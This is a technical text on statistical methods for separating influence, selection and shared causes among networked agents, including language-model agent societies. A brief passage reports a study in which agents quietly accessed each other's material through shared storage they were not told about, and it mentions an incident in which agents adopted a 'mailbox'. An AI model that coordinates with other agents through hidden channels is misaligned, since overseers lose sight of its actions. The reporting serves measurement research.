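Ties that run in only one direction offer an apparent way around the problem. Christakis and Fowler made this argument in a 2007 study of the spread of obesity. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey doesn't name Ian, Joey should influence Ian more than the reverse. A shared cause, such as a new fast-food restaurant, should affect both equally. On this view, a larger regression coefficient from Joey to Ian than from Ian to Joey is evidence of influence.

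Shalizi and Thomas tested the argument in a simulated network of 400 people with no influence at all:

1. Each person received a hidden trait X, drawn evenly between 0 and 1. Two people were more likely to become acquaintances if their traits were similar.
2. Each person named one acquaintance as a friend, with a preference for people whose trait was close to the middle, at 0.5.
3. Each person's first outcome was (X − 0.5)³ plus a little noise. At each of two further steps, the outcome rose by 0.4X plus noise.
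4. A regression predicted each person's final outcome from their own previous outcome and from the two earlier outcomes of the friend they had named and of anyone who had named them.

They repeated this 5,000 times with new people and new networks. The coefficient for the named friend's previous outcome was negative in 4,010 runs, although it should have been positive as often as negative. It also tended to be larger in magnitude than the coefficient in the other direction. The difference between the two coefficients had the same sign in about 77% of runs, compared with the 50% that a fair test would give.

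The asymmetry arises in the simulation because the people others name have traits closer to the middle than the people who name them, and the curve relating trait to outcome has a different slope in the middle than at the ends. A straight-line regression therefore fits the two groups differently. Both features are plausible on an agent platform, where widely followed agents may differ from their followers and scores often level off near a maximum. The simulation doesn't show how large the asymmetry typically is, so a very large one could still be evidence of influence if someone worked out how much selection alone can produce.

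### Partner choice among language-model agents

Language-model agents choose partners similar to themselves. For *Homophily-induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-based Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), Mehdizadeh and Hilbert asked ten models which attributes people look for in others like themselves, then used the most common answers as two-valued attributes for agents that formed a network. Hilbert's *Multi-AI-Agent Social Networks* reports that ChatGPT agents sorted themselves by similarity the most, Gemini agents built the most fragmented networks, and Claude and Llama agents fell in between. The base model can therefore affect which agents meet as well as what they do.

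Two studies looked for both selection and influence on Chirper.ai, a social network where all the users are language-model agents. In one, *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, Hashemi and Macy (2026) analysed 7 million posts by 32,000 agents. At the moment of connecting, agents were 1.91 times as likely to follow similar agents, so at least some of the similarity existed before any contact through the link. Connected agents then became much more similar over the following year, which Hashemi and Macy read as a sign of influence. But two agents with similar hidden traits might have changed in the same way without a link. Ruling this out would require comparing connected pairs with equally similar pairs that never connected.

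Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026), in *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents*, had a model give each of about 20,000 agents a weekly rating of how masculine or feminine its language was. In the first eight weeks, a difference of one standard deviation between two agents' ratings lowered the odds of a new link between them by 17.5%. This preference for similar agents later faded and briefly reversed. To measure influence, they regressed each agent's weekly change in rating on its own previous rating and the average previous rating of the agents it followed. The estimated influence was positive and statistically significant only in weeks 33 to 48.

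Their regression includes a constant for each agent, which removes the effect of hidden traits that shift its rating by the same amount every week, and a constant for each week, which removes the effect of shocks that hit all agents equally. Neither removes the effect of traits whose influence changes over time or shocks that hit only some agents. The platform used several underlying models and changed them around July 2023, months too early to explain the later result, but the researchers had no control over what else the platform changed. Their evidence for influence is better than a simple comparison of linked agents, but it still depends on whether the effects of hidden traits stayed constant.

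Moltbook, another network for AI agents, shows less sign of influence. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that many of Moltbook's specialized forums became more uniform over 18 weeks. But agents active for at least ten of those weeks did not generally become more alike. Newcomers' first posts had an average similarity of 0.47 to the forum they joined and 0.34 to a random other forum, which suggests that forums attract agents that already fit in.

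However, an agent writes each post in response to both its system prompt and the current thread, so even its first post may reflect the forum. Public profiles explained only 5.6% of the variation in newcomers' similarity, and the system prompts, which might explain more, were not in the data. The evidence against gradual influence, which comes from long-standing members, is stronger than the evidence for selection, which comes from newcomers' similarity. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) also reports that Moltbook agents interact a great deal but hardly change, so frequent contact is weak evidence of influence.

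### Recording the shared cause

The most direct remedy is to measure the shared cause and hold it fixed. This works for causes that an operator controls, such as the model version, the prompt and the task. It fails mainly when the measure is rough, because holding a rough measure fixed removes only part of the correlation, as in the example of the three agents.

A better measure of easiness is the average score of reference agents that do the same tasks and have no contact with the team. If each reference score has a loading of 0.6 and independent noise, the average of three correlates at 0.79 with true easiness, and the average of 20 at 0.96. Controlling for the average of 20 reduces the correlation between two team members from 0.36 to about 0.04. This only removes the effect of reactions that the reference agents share with the team. If the team runs on one model and the reference agents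 on others, a weakness specific to the team's model will still look like influence among team members.

Adjusting for too many variables can also cause errors. Adjusting for something that the agents themselves affect (a collider), such as the length of the discussion, can create a correlation between agents that don't influence each other. Adjusting for the base model can hide real influence if agents with the same model mostly talk to each other, because a habit that spreads within that group then looks like a property of its model.

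### Comparing agents that never met

An investigator doesn't need to identify the shared cause if they can compare agents that worked together with agents that did the same tasks separately. If each task was run at least twice, they can make this comparison with existing data by pairing agent A from one run with agent B from another run of the same task. These two agents faced the same task but couldn't influence each other.

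Suppose A's and B's scores correlate at 0.50 in the same run and at 0.36 across different runs of the same task. The extra 0.14 comes from something that happened within the run. Estimating A's influence on B from this gap also requires knowing how much A's score varies among runs of one task. If A's own scores in two runs of the same task correlate at 0.36, that variation makes up the other 0.64 of A's variance. Under a linear model in which only A affects B, the influence is 0.14 / 0.64 ≈ 0.22. However, the comparison doesn't show the direction of influence, because the same gap could arise if B influenced A or if each influenced the other.

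In *BOUNDARY_SYNC*, Liu (2026) made a related comparison with groups of five GPT-4o agents. Over ten rounds, the agents gave probabilities for five ways of describing gender stereotypes at work. In some groups, each agent periodically received its own previous answer combined with the average answer of the others. Liu measured how far each new answer moved from the previous position, divided by the same quantity in an isolated baseline group. This ratio was 0.80 with communication and 0.98 without it. It was 1.08 when irrelevant Wikipedia text replaced the other agents' answers, so extra text alone didn't have the same effect.

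This is good evidence that the messages changed the agents' behaviour, but it doesn't show how much of the change came from other agents. The messages also reminded each agent of its own position, which could have made the agent more consistent. Liu points out that the experiment had no control with only this reminder, and treats the result as an upper bound on influence between agents. The measure also doesn't reliably show whether agents became more alike, because it compares each agent with its own blended position rather than directly with the other agents. In groups of three, the ratio rose above 1, but those results lack confidence intervals.

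Comparing agents in the same run with agents that never met doesn't isolate influence if runs have shared causes of their own. Two agents in one run may both receive a faulty search result that didn't appear in the other run. This raises their correlation only within that run, just as influence would. Recording search results, or replaying the same ones in every run, removes this particular cause.

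The opposite problem is contact that nobody noticed. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) gave agents a shared storage area without telling them that others used it. Agents running on GPT-6 Astra accessed each other's material in 50 of 50 simulated worlds. Without an instruction to check the workspace again before submitting, they did so in 1 of 50. Ordinary caches and scratch folders can create the same kind of channel. If supposedly separate agents share one, the comparison will understate influence. Giving each agent private storage while changing nothing else, as the study's control does, is a good way to avoid this.

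When agents choose their partners, pairs that met may also be more alike than pairs that didn't. One solution is to find a comparison partner that is just as similar but cannot have the same influence. Shalizi and Thomas describe a study of widowhood by Elwert and Christakis that used ex-wives as the comparison. Assigning contact at random is more reliable, and "Testing influence by intervention" explains how.

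### Removing a common factor

If nobody recorded the shared cause, one can estimate it from the agents' own scores and subtract it. The simplest estimate is the group's average in each run. When all agents have the same loading on the cause, subtracting the average removes the cause completely but also creates the negative correlation of −1/(n − 1) derived in the second section. For three otherwise independent agents with equal variances, that correlation is −0.5.

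Leaving the two agents of interest out of the average creates the opposite error. With three agents, this means subtracting agent 3's score from the scores of agents 1 and 2. Both differences then contain agent 3's noise, so they correlate at +0.5 even when all three agents are independent. Averaging k independent agents instead of one reduces the correlation to 1/(k + 1), or about 0.05 for 20 agents.

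Factor analysis avoids part of the problem by estimating each agent's loading. With three agents, there are three correlations and three loadings, so a shared cause can fit the data perfectly, as the false path model did. Four agents allow a test, because if a single shared cause explains all the correlations, the products ρ_12 ρ_34, ρ_13 ρ_24 and ρ_14 ρ_23 are equal. For four agents with loadings of 0.6, each product is 0.36² ≈ 0.13. If agents 1 and 2 instead correlate at 0.55, the first product is 0.20 and the single-cause model doesn't fit. Those two agents have another connection, which could be influence in either direction or a second shared cause, such as a base model that only they use.

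Influence can look exactly like a common factor. Suppose one agent influences ten others with strength 0.6 each, and nothing else connects them. The ten will correlate with one another at 0.36, as they would if they shared a task difficulty. An investigator who removes the common factor would also remove the first agent's influence, which may be what they wanted to find.

Li and colleagues applied a form of factor removal to Moltbook by subtracting the platform's average language use each week, in case all agents were drifting together. This raised the number of forums becoming more uniform from 23 to 32 out of 42. The general result held, but whether some forums appeared to be converging depended on the adjustment.

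### Searches that allow hidden causes

The PC algorithm from the section on path models assumes that nothing unrecorded affects two agents. An extension called FCI (fast causal inference) drops this assumption. Like PC, it tests which agents become uncorrelated when others stay fixed, but its diagram has more kinds of links. A → B means that A influences B, directly or through others. A ↔ B means that neither influences the other, so a hidden cause must connect them. A small circle at one end of a link means that the data don't show whether an arrowhead belongs there.

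FCI reveals almost nothing about the three agents that never interact. Each pair stays correlated whether or not the third agent is held fixed, so the algorithm links every pair and puts a circle, meaning "undetermined", at both ends of each link. This is at least less misleading than a path model with two false influences.

Private inputs help FCI distinguish a shared cause from influence between agents. Suppose a hidden cause affects agents 1 and 2, which also have private inputs x_1 and x_2, respectively. If x_1 is uncorrelated with agent 2 and x_2 is uncorrelated with agent 1, both agents are colliders. FCI then draws a double-headed arrow between them, which correctly indicates that neither influences the other.

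If agent 1 also influences agent 2, FCI can rule out influence in the reverse direction but leaves a circle at agent 1's end of the link. The circle means that FCI does not determine whether agent 1 influences agent 2, because x_1 remains correlated with agent 2 even when agent 1's score is fixed, as it would if x_1 affected agent 2 directly. An investigator who knows that x_1 is private can calculate the influence with the ratio from the previous section, but FCI does not use that fact unless the investigator supplies it.

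The algorithm still relies on faithfulness and on tests that can miss weak correlations. The original version also excludes mutual influence. Shalizi and Thomas add that every such search they knew of needs many independent cases. A team with thousands of separate runs provides them, but a social network of connected agents does not, however large it is.

### Bounds and sensitivity analysis

An investigator who can't remove the hidden cause can still work out the range of possible influences. The economist Charles Manski developed bounds that require no assumption about hidden causes. Suppose agent A is right in half of all runs, and agent B is right in 80% of those runs and 40% of the others. If someone made A right every time, B would still be right in the 40% of all runs where both were already right. In the half where A had been wrong, B could be right anywhere from 0% to 100% of the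 time, so B's overall success rate would be between 40% and 90%. If someone made A wrong every time, the same reasoning gives a range of 20% to 70%.

The effect of A being right is therefore between −30 and +70 percentage points. When the cause and outcome each have two possible values, bounds of this kind are always 100 points wide and include zero. If we assume that a correct answer from A never harms B, the lower bound rises to zero, but the data alone still don't show that A has any influence.

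Sensitivity analysis narrows the range by limiting how strong the hidden cause can be. Suppose influence can run only from A to B, and a hidden cause affects A with strength λ_A and B directly with strength λ_B. In standard-deviation units, the tracing rules give

ρ_AB = b + λ_A λ_B, so b = ρ_AB − λ_A λ_B

If the correlation is 0.36, a hidden cause that affects each agent with a strength of 0.6 is enough to reduce the estimated influence to zero. If there is good reason to believe that both strengths lie between 0 and 0.4, the influence must be between 0.20 and 0.36. If the hidden cause might also help one agent and harm the other, with neither effect larger than 0.4, the upper limit rises to 0.52.

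A limit on how much agents influence each other has to come from information beyond the correlation. Shalizi and Thomas show that when agents select their partners, hidden effects of the right strength can produce any regression coefficient. They suggest looking for bounds that use more of the pattern in the data, but leave this to future research.

For language-model agents, a good benchmark is the correlation between similar models that do the same tasks without contact. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the errors of judges from different companies had a correlation of 0.42. That is more than enough to explain a correlation of 0.36 between two agents in a team without any influence, so if no better benchmark is available for their task, the range of estimates for influence has to include zero.

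## Recovering a whole network from repeated outcomes

A group of N agents has N(N − 1) possible direct influences, or 20 for five agents and 2,450 for 50. Each pair of agents has only one correlation, so there are half as many correlations as possible influences. To recover a whole network, economists also record something that varies separately for each agent, such as its inputs, and observe the group many times. Even then, the method can fail if the network is too regular.

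### The reflection problem

Suppose four agents answer questions in one shared chat. Before each run, agent j receives a document of quality x_j, and its score is y_j. The other agents can benefit in two ways, by reading agent j's answer or by reading the document itself, which it pastes into the chat. If W_ij is the share of agent i's attention that goes to agent j, and scores are measured from their means, the model is

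y_i = ρ Σ_j W_ij y_j + β x_i + γ Σ_j W_ij x_j + e_i

Here β is the effect of an agent's own document, ρ is the strength of influence through the other agents' answers, and γ is the strength of influence through their documents. The direct influence of agent j's outcome on agent i's is B_ij = ρW_ij. If γ is zero, the documents are private inputs, as in "When agents influence each other".

In 1993, the economist Charles Manski described the difficulty of separating ρ from γ and named it the reflection problem. The distinction matters because only influence through outcomes creates feedback between the agents.

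In the shared chat, each agent gives a third of its attention to each of the other three. Multiplying W by itself gives 1/3 on the diagonal and 2/9 everywhere else, so

W² = (2/3)W + (1/3)I

Two steps of influence therefore lead back to the same four agents, in a fixed mixture. The same is true of three steps or more. As a result, the agents' responses to the documents contain only two different numbers, namely how much a document raises its owner's score and how much it raises each of the others'. These two numbers cannot determine three unknowns. If they are 1 and 0.1, for example, both of these explanations fit:

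| Explanation | β | ρ | γ | Effect on each other agent if someone raises agent 1's answer by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents use only each other's documents | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Agents use only each other's answers | 0.975 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.1 |

In 2009, Bramoullé, Djebbari and Fortin showed when the problem disappears for a known network. De Paula and colleagues, who build on their result, write that the data determine ρ, β and γ if I, W and W² are linearly independent, meaning that none of the three matrices is a weighted sum of the other two.

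Missing ties help satisfy this condition. Suppose agent 1 reads only agent 2, and agent 2 reads only agent 3. Agent 3's document raises agent 2's score by ρβ + γ. It can reach agent 1 only through agent 2's answer, so it raises agent 1's score by ρ(ρβ + γ). Dividing agent 1's increase by agent 2's gives ρ, unless both are zero.

Groups of different sizes help too, even if every agent in a group reads all the others. In a group of two, the first explanation in the table predicts that one agent's document raises the other's score by 0.30, and the second predicts 0.26. This comparison assumes that ρ, β and γ are the same in both group sizes. Detecting such a small difference would also take many runs.

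### When the network itself is unknown

Since the weights are rarely on record, de Paula and colleagues treat W as unknown. Their data are a panel, which contains the outcome and input of each of N agents in each of T instances. An instance can be a year, a market or, for AI agents, a run. The panel equation adds two constants to the model above:

y_it = ρ Σ_j W_ij y_jt + β x_it + γ Σ_j W_ij x_jt + α_i + α_t + e_it

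As in the regression by Fadaei and colleagues, α_i is a constant for each agent and α_t a constant for each instance. Leaving these constants aside and solving the equations together gives the reduced form, in which outcomes depend only on inputs:

y_t = Π x_t + v_t, where Π = (I − ρW)⁻¹(βI + γW)

The entry Π_ij is the total change in agent i's outcome when agent j's input rises by 1. A regression of the outcomes on everyone's inputs estimates it, provided that the inputs vary enough and are unrelated to the residuals. Expanding the inverse shows how the network affects Π:

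Π = βI + (ρβ + γ)(W + ρW² + ρ²W³ + …)

The term in W contains influence that takes one step, the term in W² influence that takes two, and so on. The remaining task is to work back from Π to W, ρ, β and γ, which requires five assumptions:

1. No agent influences itself directly, so W_ii = 0.
2. Influence dies out as it spreads. This means that ρ lies between −1 and 1, and that for each agent the absolute values of ρW_ij add up to less than 1.
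3. The two kinds of influence do not cancel, so ρβ + γ is not zero. If it were, Π would equal βI and the network would leave no trace in the data.
4. At least one agent's weights add up to 1. Otherwise, doubling all the weights while halving ρ and γ would leave the data unchanged.
5. The diagonal entries of W² are not all equal.

The diagonal entry of W² for agent i is Σ_j W_ij W_ji, the weight that returns to the agent after two steps. The assumption requires this entry to differ between at least two agents, which excludes any network that looks the same from every agent's position, including the four-agent chat, where every entry is 1/3. It also excludes a pipeline in which no two agents read each other, because every entry is then zero. The assumptions are sufficient but not necessary, so the data may still determine the influences in a pipeline, especially if its order is known.

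A ring of five agents shows why linear independence isn't enough when W is unknown. Suppose each agent gives half its attention to each of its two neighbours, with β = 1, ρ = 0.5 and γ = 0.5. Π is exactly the same if each agent ignores its neighbours and reads the other two agents instead, with ρ = 1.5 and γ = −2.5. The two networks have no link in common, yet I, W and W² are linearly independent in both, so that condition alone can't rule out the alternative. The second assumption does rule out this alternative, because its ρ exceeds 1.

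In an example where all five assumptions hold, agents 1 and 2 read each other and agent 3 works alone. Suppose the regression gives

| Outcome | Agent 1's input | Agent 2's input | Agent 3's input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.604 | 0.681 | 0 |
| Agent 2 | 0.681 | 0.604 | 0 |
| Agent 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.400 |

The zeros mean that no influence passes between agent 3 and the others, so agent 3's response to its own input gives β = 0.4. Agent 1 can only be reading agent 2, so W_12 = 1, and W_21 = 1 by symmetry. Multiplying the reduced form by I − ρW then gives 0.604 − 0.681ρ = 0.4, so ρ = 0.3, and γ = 0.681 − 0.3 × 0.604 = 0.5. Without agent 3, there would be only two numbers for three unknowns, as in the shared chat. Agent 3 identifies β for the other two because the model assumes that β is the same for every agent.

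In general, the five assumptions leave at most two possible solutions. If ρ is positive and no weight is negative, there is only one. If ρ is negative, meaning that outcomes push each other apart, the solution is still unique when no weight is negative, influence can travel from every agent to every other, and ρ is above about −0.71.

Shared shocks require a stronger version of the fourth assumption. Subtracting the group's average in each run removes α_t only if every agent's weights add up to 1. Otherwise an easy task gives a bigger boost to agents that put more total weight on others. De Paula and colleagues prove that no other transformation of this kind solves the problem in general. They also provide a test of the assumption, since equal row totals in W imply equal row totals in Π.

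### Estimating many links from few instances

With 50 agents and 30 runs, an ordinary regression cannot estimate all the entries of Π, because each agent's equation has more inputs than there are runs. de Paula and colleagues handle this by assuming that most links are absent. Their estimator, called an adaptive elastic net, chooses W, ρ, β and γ to minimize

misfit + p_1 Σ|W_ij| + p_2 Σ W_ij²

The misfit is small when the prediction errors for each agent's outcome are uncorrelated with every agent's input. The penalty on absolute values sets many weak links to exactly zero, and the penalty on squares makes the choice of links more reliable when inputs are correlated. In a second round, the estimator drops the links that the first round set to zero and penalizes each remaining link more heavily the weaker its first-round estimate was. A final regression re-estimates ρ, β and γ, using the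 inputs of agents two steps away as instruments.

The estimator was tested on simulated data from four networks: two artificial ones with 30 agents each, a friendship network at an Illinois high school, and a network of households in an Indian village. With five instances, the method correctly identified over 85% of the absent links and most of the real ones. With 25 instances, it found at least 85% of the real links in every network.

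The figure for absent links is weak evidence of accuracy because most possible links are absent. If 2% of the possible links among 30 agents exist, there are about 17 real links and 853 absent ones. Wrongly reporting 10% of the absent links as real would add about 85 false links to the 17 real ones, while a method that reported no links would score 100% on this measure. The section "Checking an inferred network before relying on it" returns to error rates over many pairs. The paper's rule of thumb is that there should be more instances than real links, so this network would need at least 18 instances.

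### Tax competition between US states

De Paula and colleagues used data on the 48 mainland US states from 1962 to 2015 to estimate which other states each state reacts to when setting taxes. Studies of tax competition usually assume that a state reacts to the states next to it. The outcome was the two-year change in a state's taxes, and the inputs were its income per person, unemployment rate and proportions of young and elderly residents.

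| | Geographic neighbours | Recovered network |
|---|---|---|
| Links | 214 | 144 |
| Links found in both | 79 | 79 |
| Clustering coefficient | 0.194 | 0.026 |
| Share of links that are mutual | 100% | 29.2% |

The clustering coefficient is the share of connected groups of three that form a complete triangle. Its low value means that states whose taxes are influenced by the same state rarely influence each other. Delaware, a well-known low-tax state, influences more states than any other, while five states, including New Jersey and Wisconsin, influence none. California reacts more strongly to Colorado and Maine than to its neighbours Nevada and Oregon. The estimated ρ is 0.61, with a standard error of 0.22.

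The recovered network is clearly not random. If its 144 links were spread randomly over the 2,256 possible ones, about 14 would connect geographic neighbours, but 79 do. However, neighbouring states share regional booms and recessions, which the yearly constants don't remove. There are more links than years of data, contrary to the rule of thumb. And because the weights for each state must add up to 1, the method always assigns at least one influence to every state. Individual links, such as Maine's influence on California, are therefore much less certain than the general result that geography is a poor predictor of who influences whom.

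### The panel model and AI agents

People who run AI agents can meet some of these conditions more easily than tax researchers can. They can repeat a task hundreds of times, assign documents at random, and use an exposure log to identify which entries of W must be zero. In the simulations, partial knowledge of the network improved the estimates. The paper mentions a study of 1,500 British hospital consultants over 15 years that became feasible because it allowed links only between doctors who had worked in the same hospital.

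The assumption about the diagonal of W² is harder to meet. A natural way to build a group is to have several copies of one model read the same chat, but this creates the kind of symmetric network that the method excludes. An operator could break the symmetry by hiding some agents' messages from others, or by adding an agent that works alone, as in the three-agent example.

A common β requires all agents to benefit equally from an input, which is also doubtful if they run on different models. Documents and answers may not travel along the same links, since agents may post answers in a chat but keep documents in private folders. Recording several kinds of input relaxes both assumptions, because each then has to hold for only one kind of input.

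Whether the other assumptions hold depends on the design of the system. One is that most links are absent, which is true in a pipeline or in a group where everyone reads the same leader, but not in a chat where everyone reads everyone. Another is that the weights stay constant, which is false if agents are learning, or if a coder reads the tester's messages only when a test has failed. If the weights change, the estimate is at best a rough average over situations.

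### Learning from joint choices

Sometimes the only record is what each agent finally chose. Honorio and Ortiz (2015), in *Learning the Structure and Parameters of Large-Population Graphical Games from Behavioral Data*, infer influence from such records by treating the choices as the outcome of a game. In a linear influence game, each agent i chooses +1 or −1, which could stand for voting yes or no. Each other agent j has a weight w_ij on agent i, and agent i has a threshold b_i. It prefers +1 if

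Σ_j w_ij x_j > b_i

and −1 if the sum is below the threshold. If the two are equal, either choice is acceptable. A set of choices is an equilibrium, more precisely a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, if no agent would want to change its own choice given everyone else's.

The method assumes that with probability q the group ends up in one of the game's equilibria, each equally likely, and otherwise in some other combination of choices. The learned game's equilibria should therefore include the observed choices and few others. Without the limit on other equilibria, a game with all weights and thresholds at zero would fit perfectly, because every combination of choices is an equilibrium of that game.

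Counting a game's equilibria is too slow for large groups, so Honorio and Ortiz use approximations. One fits a separate logistic regression for each agent, predicting its choice from all the others' choices, with a penalty that favours few links. With two agents and no penalty, the regressions in both directions give the same weight, so, like partial correlations, they don't show which agent influences the other.

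The data reveal at most which combinations of choices are equilibria. Honorio and Ortiz describe three games among three agents, with all thresholds at zero, whose only equilibria are "all choose +1" and "all choose −1":

- Agent 1 influences agent 2 with weight 1/2, and agent 2 influences agent 3 with weight 1.
- Agent 1 influences agent 2 with weight 2 and agent 3 with weight 1.
- Every agent influences every other with weight 1.

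No number of recorded votes can distinguish these games, but an intervention might. If all three agents have chosen −1 and someone forces agent 2 to switch, agent 3 follows in the first game and nobody does in the second. When several games fit the votes equally well, Honorio and Ortiz prefer the one with the fewest links. This makes the result easier to read, but the omission of a link isn't evidence that one agent doesn't influence another.

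In tests on simulated games, the method recovered the equilibria of a four-agent game perfectly from 50 observations when 90% of the observations were equilibria. With 20 agents, it worked best if the true game had fewer than about 20 equilibria. The theoretical guarantee is weak for large groups, because the number of observations needed to keep the same total error grows roughly with the fifth power of the number of agents.

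Honorio and Ortiz also applied the method to votes in the US Senate from 2007 to 2009. In the learned network, senators mostly influence members of their own party, and Republicans are more tightly connected than Democrats. Barack Obama, John McCain, Hillary Clinton and Joe Biden have very little direct influence on others, and Obama influences only Russ Feingold. They suggest this is because these four senators were busy running for president.

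They also warn that the graph does not identify true direct influences, which would take controlled experiments to confirm. Senators may agree because they share opinions, but apart from a fixed threshold for each senator, the model can explain agreement only as influence.

This problem also arises with language models that tend to make the same mistakes. Also, agents that stop after a fixed number of turns may not have reached an equilibrium. An operator can check this by showing each agent the others' final choices and asking whether it would change its own.

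### How many cascades are enough

Influence can also leave a record in a cascade, where a behaviour such as a new tactic spreads from agent to agent. In the independent cascade model, each agent i that has just adopted the behaviour gets one chance to pass it on to agent j, and succeeds with probability p_ij. If two agents with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2 try at the same time, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6.

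*Inferring Graphs from Cascades* (Pouget-Abadie and Horel, 2015) rewrites this model so that influences add up. If θ_ij = −log(1 − p_ij), the probability that agent j adopts the behaviour is 1 − exp(−Σ_i θ_ij), where the sum is over all agents i that are trying to influence j. The method estimates the influences on each agent separately, with a penalty on their total that sets most of them to zero.

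For a network of m agents, each with at most s direct influences on it, the method needs on the order of s log m measurements per agent. A measurement is one time step at which the agent could still have adopted the behaviour, so a single cascade may provide several. Earlier methods for general networks needed on the order of s² log m or more, and no method can do much better than s log(m/s).

A large group is therefore much less of a problem than an agent with many influences on it. Going from 100 to 1,000 agents raises the requirement by only half, whereas doubling the number of influences on an agent doubles it. With five influences on an agent (s = 5), s log m is about 23 for 100 agents and 35 for 1,000. The actual number of measurements also depends on a constant that the formula leaves out, which is determined by the strength of the influences and how much the set of active agents varies.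 If two agents always adopt a behaviour at the same time, it is impossible to tell which of them influenced a third, however many cascades are observed. Copies of one model with the same prompt may come close to this.

Giving each agent only one chance to influence another is unrealistic for language-model agents, because a message usually stays in the reader's context. The framework also covers a version in which agents can keep influencing others after adopting, which probably fits better. A more serious problem is that agents may invent the behaviour independently, while the model attributes every adoption after the start to an agent that adopted earlier. In the Hugging Face incident, one agent probably thought of a mailbox independently, but the model would have had to attribute its adoption to another agent.

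### Ranking influence in a known network

Even if the links are known, it isn't obvious which agent has the most influence on the group. Kayaalp and Sayed (2023), in *Causal Influences over Social Learning Networks*, study agents that are trying to find out which of several hypotheses is true. In every round, each agent updates its beliefs with new evidence of its own and then averages them with the beliefs of the agents it follows. To define the total influence of agent m on agent k, Kayaalp and Sayed imagine fixing m's belief permanently:

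C_m→k = k's long-run belief in the truth − the same belief when m's is fixed

In the basic version of the model, everyone eventually becomes certain of the truth if nobody interferes, so the first term is 1. Suppose there are two hypotheses and four agents that give equal weight to everyone's beliefs, including their own. If someone fixes agent m's belief at 50%, the others' belief in the truth settles at

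1 / (1 + e^(−D))

where D is the sum of the other three agents' informativeness, a measure of how clearly their own evidence favours the truth. If each of them has an informativeness of 0.1, they end up only 57% confident, so agent m's influence is 0.43. If each has an informativeness of 1, they end up 95% confident, and m's influence is 0.05. The same agent in the same network can therefore be powerful or nearly powerless, depending on how much the others know.

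Kayaalp and Sayed propose ranking the agents with an algorithm called CausalRank, which gives an agent a high score if it influences agents that are influential themselves. In a simulation with 11 agents, they added fake followers to a random agent. The agent rose in a ranking by follower count, but its CausalRank hardly changed, because the fake followers influenced no influential agents.

Estimating these influences requires a record of everyone's stated beliefs over time and a list of who follows whom, because the method doesn't discover links itself. It gives each agent's sources equal weight, treats any change in belief that these sources can't explain as the effect of the agent's own evidence, and puts both into the formula. In the simulation, making two agents' evidence more similar changed the correlation between their beliefs but not their influence on each other, because the formula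 uses only the weights and the average strength of each agent's evidence.

Kayaalp and Sayed also applied the method to 20 Twitter users who posted about cryptocurrencies, with a language model rating how favourable each post was to Bitcoin. Elon Musk had a large estimated influence on all the others. Another user had a strong estimated influence on someone who didn't follow them, apparently through Musk. There is no independent record of who influenced these users, and equal weights are a strong assumption when one of them has 140 million followers.

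Equal weights are also doubtful for language models, because Minegishi and colleagues found that the largest model tends to steer the discussion. But the other data are easy to collect, because an operator can ask every agent for its probabilities after each round. The operator can also carry out the intervention that Kayaalp and Sayed only imagine, by replacing one agent's message with the same fixed statement in every round. The operator can then compare the other agents' final beliefs with the formula's prediction.

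## Using the order of events

A later outcome cannot change an earlier one, so records of successive rounds give evidence about the direction of influence that same-round correlations lack. The economist Clive Granger turned this idea into a statistical test in 1969. If agent j's past outcomes improve a prediction of agent i's next outcome that already uses i's own past, econometricians say that j "Granger-causes" i. The term refers to prediction, and whether j also influences i depends on how often their outcomes were recorded and what else affected them.

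### Granger's test

The test compares two regressions. One predicts agent i's outcome in round t from its own p previous outcomes, and the other adds the p previous outcomes of agent j:

y_i(t) = c + Σ_k a_k y_i(t − k) + e(t)

y_i(t) = c + Σ_k a_k y_i(t − k) + Σ_k b_k y_j(t − k) + e(t)

The sums run from k = 1 to p. If RSS_1 and RSS_2 are the two regressions' sums of squared errors over T rounds, the test statistic is

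F = [(RSS_1 − RSS_2)/p] / [RSS_2/(T − 2p − 1)]

A large F means that adding j's past reduces the error in predicting i by more than chance would. The coefficients b_k estimate j's influence on i at each delay. Swapping the agents tests the other direction separately, so the two tests can show influence one way, both ways or neither.

Suppose two agents influence each other with strength 0.3, with a delay of one round. Each agent is also subject to independent noise with variance 1 in every round. In one version, an agent's last outcome has no direct effect on its own next outcome. In the other, each agent carries over half of its last outcome.

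| | No carry-over | Half carried over |
|---|---|---|
| Same-round correlation | 0 | 0.45 |
| Correlation of one agent's outcome with the other's previous outcome | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Influence estimated by lagged regression, each direction | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Transfer entropy, each direction (bits) | 0.068 | 0.092 |

Without carry-over, the same-round correlation is zero even though each agent influences the other. With carry-over, a good round for one agent raises both agents' next outcomes, so their outcomes are correlated. The regression returns 0.3 in both versions. It doesn't need private inputs, which would be necessary to estimate simultaneous mutual influence (see "When agents influence each other").

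The second row shows why the regression has to include an agent's own past. When each agent carries over half of its previous outcome, the lagged correlation is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.53, but only the 0.3 is influence. The rest arises because the two agents' previous outcomes were correlated.

A shared cause that affects both agents in the same round and then disappears, such as a search tool that fails once, doesn't bias the regression either. It makes the agents' noise correlate within that round, but the noise is still independent from one round to the next.

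### Transfer entropy

Granger's test detects only linear effects on the average outcome. Suppose a reviewer's long comments make a coder's next score either much better or much worse, with no change on average. A linear regression finds nothing, although the reviewer clearly affects the coder. Transfer entropy, which the physicist Thomas Schreiber introduced in 2000, can detect such effects. It is the reduction in uncertainty about agent i's next outcome when j's past joins i's own past:

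TE(j → i) = H(y_i(t) | past of i) − H(y_i(t) | past of i and j)

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The difference is the mutual information between i's next outcome and j's past, given i's own past.

For jointly normal data, the two methods are equivalent. A normal variable with variance v has an entropy of ½ log₂(2πe v) bits. If v_1 and v_2 are the error variances of the two regressions, the terms that don't involve the variances cancel:

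TE(j → i) = ½ log₂(v_1/v_2)

Granger's F depends on the same ratio. In the example without carry-over, the variances are 1.10 and 1, which gives 0.068 bits. Over 80 rounds, the same ratio gives an F of about 7.6, well above the 4.0 that the usual 5% test requires.

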